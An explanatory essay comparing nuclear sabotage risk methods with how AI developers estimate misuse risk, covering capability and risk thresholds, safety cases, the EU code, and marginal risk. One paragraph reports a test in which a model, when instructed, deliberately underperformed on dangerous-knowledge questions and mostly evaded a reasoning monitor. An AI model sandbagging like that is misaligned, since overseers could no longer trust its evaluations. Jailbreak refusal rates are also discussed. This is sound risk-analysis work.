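
OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the company's guide levels on three of four tests. It scored 56% on one set of virology questions, where 31% would put a human expert at about the 80th percentile. OpenAI calls the High rating a precaution and says that further laboratory studies might change it.

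All these decisions resemble the design basis threat, the attacker that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. Each starts from a specified attacker, such as a novice or an expert team, and depends on what that attacker could do with the model. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic required itself to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" a model, which assumes that such attempts will happen. It then concentrated on the most prominent and likely paths to a weapon, so it still relied partly on a judgement about likelihood to decide which attacks the defence had to cover.

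Anthropic's policy of February 2026 also requires a risk report every three to six months that assesses the overall level of risk. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post, says that two of the four risk ratings in the August report had risen since February but none was above "low". A rating like this combines the chance of an attempt, the chance of success and the harm, so readers can't tell which of them Anthropic thinks is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong forum post, notes that Anthropic set out its model of harm from misaligned AI more formally than its model of chemical and biological weapons.

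### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk from their most advanced models. The NRC declined to do this for sabotage.

But the code lets a company either report numerical ranges for probability and impact or just write that the probability is "unlikely" and the impact "high". The company must also define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, but adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. A company can therefore follow the code with a capability threshold and a verbal rating, much as developers already do.

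The code treats forecasts of capability differently. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and may give a probability distribution. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, companies that signed the code have discussed combining such forecasts into an industry-wide view. Companies can find out within a year or two that a forecast was wrong and learn from the mistake. The forecasts cover what AI will be able to do, but not how many people will misuse it.

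The code's approach to model theft is close to the nuclear one. Each company has to name the kinds of attacker that its security should stop, including outsiders and its own staff, but it doesn't have to estimate the probability that any of them will try.

### Reactor sabotage and AI misuse compared

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose estimating the missing numbers. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If 50 groups each made 40 attempts a year, 5% succeeded and each success cost $1 million, the expected loss would be $100 million a year.

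The kind of misuse determines whether anyone can estimate these quantities better for AI than for reactors. The table gives a judgement on each point, and the reasons follow.

| Compared with reactor sabotage | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Easier for common attacks, but not for disasters | About as hard |
| Visibility of attempts | Easier if the developer runs the model | Somewhat easier if the developer runs the model |
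| Speed of change | Much harder | Harder |
| Limit on the worst outcome | Harder | Harder |
| Fixed design to analyse | Harder | Somewhat harder |
| Speed at which attackers adapt | Much harder | Somewhat harder |

Sholly's record of insider sabotage at nuclear plants has eleven incidents, while Murray and colleagues describe a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks that drew on more than 12,000. With that many cases, analysts can check an estimate for a common crime such as phishing (using fake messages to steal passwords) within months. They have much less data on the attacks that matter most to a developer. Touzet and colleagues cite a review that found a serious lack of data on rare but very costly cyber incidents, partly because victims often keep them secret. For biological misuse, analysts have no long list of small attacks to extrapolate from.

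A developer that runs its own model receives an attacker's questions, whereas the owner of a reactor rarely learns of a plot before the attackers arrive. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks and biology. WDBO, a local news site, reports that one request was for help making a virus more harmful. Such records are better evidence of intent than anything available for reactors, but they include only the attempts the company noticed and leave out people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

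Developers can also miss attempts on their own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing for eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic then had another model search the chats, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or authorised attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

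By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 133 million chats implies a misuse rate below about 1 in 44 million, at 95% confidence. At that limit, a service with a billion chats a year could still receive more than 20 dangerous requests annually. The limit also assumes that the search missed nothing and that contractors behave like the public, which is doubtful. The company said the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely.

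Seeing users' requests is less useful to a developer in biology than in cyber. A legitimate virologist may ask the same question as a terrorist, and the developer can't see the laboratory work. A cyberattacker may use the model for the whole attack, in which case the developer can see the target and whether the attack worked.

**Speed of change.** A reactor may run for decades with the same basic design, so its old records remain useful. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber abilities in February 2026 and designated its first Critical one about seven months later. Seven months without an attack can rule out only rates above about five attacks a year. If the risk changes every seven months, analysts cannot collect enough evidence to test a lower estimate before it is out of date.

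New products can also change the risk without a new model. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to its system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Biological misuse probably changes more slowly, because an attacker still has to grow cells and handle equipment. But the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models can't show how much has changed since.

The *Reactor Safety Study* could argue that sabotage would do no more harm than the worst accident, because a reactor contains a limited amount of radioactive material. A virus reproduces, so the harm it could do has no similar physical limit. The top of GovAI's range for deaths in a single epidemic is 100 times the bottom.

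Cyber losses are also hard to limit because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, an attack on one system can spread to others that depend on it. Developers disagree about how bad the worst case is. OpenAI has a Critical threshold for cyber, while Anthropic leaves cyber out of the main threats in its August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the threat anyway.

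AI misuse also has a common-cause problem that reactors mostly lack. A hole in one plant's fence gives attackers access only to that plant, but if someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, everyone with access to the model can use it until the developer responds. An analyst who calculates the harm from one attacker at a time will miss this shared risk.

Engineers can build a fault tree from a plant's design drawings. Touzet and colleagues explain that AI developers have no such drawings, because training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. An analyst can include "the model refuses the request" as a branch point in an event tree, but has to estimate the probability of refusal from tests because it can't be worked out from the model's parts.

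Tests of an AI model may also mislead in a way that tests of a pump don't, because a model can deliberately underperform. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid being caught. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected this in fewer than 11% of cases. The company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to hide its abilities, though Astra did this only when told to.

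This is only a partial obstacle to estimating misuse, because an analyst can draw a tree of the attacker's project instead of the model. Making a known virus follows a fairly stable series of steps, and researchers can test whether AI helps with each one. The steps of a cyberattack are less stable. For example, in a test based on 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra found two previously unknown ones and used them in an attack.

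People trying to misuse an AI model can adapt after a failure more easily than people who attack a reactor, who may be dead or in prison after a failed attempt. Someone whose question a model refuses can rephrase it a minute later. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success, and 30 would give 93%.

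That calculation isn't a forecast, because Astra has further safeguards outside the model and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Attempts also aren't independent, because attackers learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where 100 failures help the attacker design the next message. The refusal rate for a fixed set of prompts can therefore overstate how well a model resists a determined person. OpenAI also runs a test that is closer to real misuse, in which attackers change their approach during a conversation and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt.

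Defenders can adapt quickly as well. A developer can change a filter much sooner than a nuclear plant can build a new barrier, which may take months. This helps protect the public, but it doesn't make the risk easier to estimate, because both sides keep changing the success rate the analyst is trying to measure. In biology, laboratory work slows attackers down, since a failed experiment may set them back weeks instead of minutes.

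### The case for risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm instead of what the model can do. Murray and colleagues cite aviation, where the American regulator requires that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. An AI regulator might similarly require that a model add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major epidemic.

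The best argument for such limits is that the same capability can carry very different risks depending on how many people use it. Suppose one user in a million wants to cause severe harm. A model with 100 million users would reach about 100 such people, while a trial with 200 users would probably reach none. A capability threshold would be the same for both releases. But OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. That decision makes sense only if fewer users means fewer attackers, and a risk estimate would show how much the restriction helped.

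Murray and colleagues also argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a company predicts that AI will increase cyber losses tenfold and the losses stay the same, it knows its model needs correcting. A prediction that losses will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. Anthropic's policy has this weakness. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, which one reader may take to mean a 20% increase and another a tenfold one.

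This argument works well for common cybercrime but is weak for biological attacks, where a wrong estimate might go unnoticed for centuries. The aviation example has a similar weakness, because the aviation limit covers aircraft failures, which engineers can study in components and flight records, but not hijackings.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) accept that precise figures are unrealistic for new and rare dangers. Their method, as Touzet and colleagues describe it, places each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity. To get the likelihood, it multiplies the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Suppose the capability certainly exists, the yearly chance of misuse is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and one misuse in 100 causes harm. The yearly likelihood of harm is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.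 A broad band is more honest than a single figure, but the width of this band comes entirely from the chance of misuse, which the analyst still has to supply.

### The case for capability thresholds and safety cases

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that a rule should depend on something a company can test before release. Researchers can test whether a model completes a hacking task, but not how many people will want to attack a power grid next year. A company under commercial pressure could also assume a low probability of attack and meet a risk threshold without making its model any safer, and outsiders would struggle to prove the figure wrong.

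The US Navy takes a strict version of this view in its submarine safety programme. Touzet and colleagues report that it certifies a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. It doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments for this purpose because nobody can verify them. It does use probabilities selectively for new technology, for example to assess the risk of fire from lithium-ion batteries.

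Another alternative is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest version for AI is that the model can't provide the help an attacker needs. If that is true, the probability of an attack doesn't matter, because the model would be of little use to attackers no matter how many tried.

That argument no longer applies once a model crosses the threshold, as Astra has. The developer must then rely on safeguards that sometimes fail, so the number of attempts matters again. If one serious attempt in 1,000 gets through, ten attempts a year would lead to about one success a century, while 10,000 would lead to about ten a year. So a capability threshold is a reasonable way to decide when a developer needs safeguards, but we can't use it to judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

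Safety cases also become weaker as their arguments get longer. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. Touzet and colleagues add that people trying to prove a system safe may overlook ways it could fail. They recommend using both approaches, as the nuclear industry does for accidents when it requires plants to survive some and calculates the probabilities of many others. For sabotage, however, the NRC relies on a specified attacker and leaves out the probability of an attack, so its practice gives less support to explicit estimates of misuse than to those of AI failures.

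Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This seems sensible while risk estimates are so rough. Companies would also have to explain their reasoning. For example, a company that sets a capability threshold at the point where a model can help novices would have to state how many novices it expects to attempt misuse and how much harm it is willing to accept.

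### Estimating a change in risk

A developer might still be able to estimate how much its model changes the risk, even if nobody can estimate the total. This can work for a single kind of attacker because the frequency of attempts cancels out, as it did in the 1986 ranking of reactor designs.

When there are several kinds of attacker, even the ratio by which AI raises the total risk depends on how the baseline risk is divided among them. Suppose AI multiplies the success rate of untrained attackers by ten and doesn't help experts. If experts account for three quarters of the baseline risk, as in GovAI's model, AI multiplies the total risk by 3.25 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10). If they account for only one quarter, it multiplies the total by 7.75. A laboratory trial can measure how much AI helps each group, but not how much of the baseline risk comes from that group.

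AI may also change who attempts an attack. In this invented example, AI makes cyberattacks easy enough for unskilled people to try:

| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: skilled attackers | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| With AI: skilled attackers | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| With AI: unskilled attackers | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

The number of successful attacks rises from 20 to 75, nearly a fourfold increase, but a test with skilled attackers would show only a 1.25-fold improvement. The overall success rate falls from 20% to about 7%, so someone who looked only at that rate might conclude that attackers had become less dangerous. No ratio can be calculated for the unskilled group, because its members made no attempts before.

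Analysts can correct this for cybercrime if they can count attempts and tell which ones used AI, though Murray and colleagues warn that little data links actual harm to AI. For biological attacks, analysts have to guess how many people would start trying. In GovAI's model, nearly half the increase in risk came from such a guess.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The 2026 version puts more weight on the risk from the whole industry, since if a careful company stops, careless ones may continue without it. Thezvi is glad that the August report gives both the absolute risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's models add given that everyone else's already exist.

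The marginal risk from each company's model can be close to zero even when the total risk from all of them is high. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and access to any one of them raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.1%. Withdrawing one model would leave the chance at 1.1%, because attackers could use the other four. Each company could truthfully say that it adds no risk, even though the five together have raised the risk about sevenfold. The European code has an exemption based on similar reasoning: a model doesn't have to meet the code's security requirements if a more capable one is already available to download. Theft of the weaker model would add little risk, but the exemption doesn't reduce the total risk.

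Small increases can also build up. If a company compares each new model with the previous one and accepts any increase of up to 20%, ten releases could multiply the risk by about six without breaking the rule. Murray and colleagues avoid this by measuring every increase from a fixed baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. That baseline will become harder to check as AI spreads. Once nearly all cybercriminals use AI, analysts will have to rely on records of older attacks on older software to estimate what attackers would have done without it.
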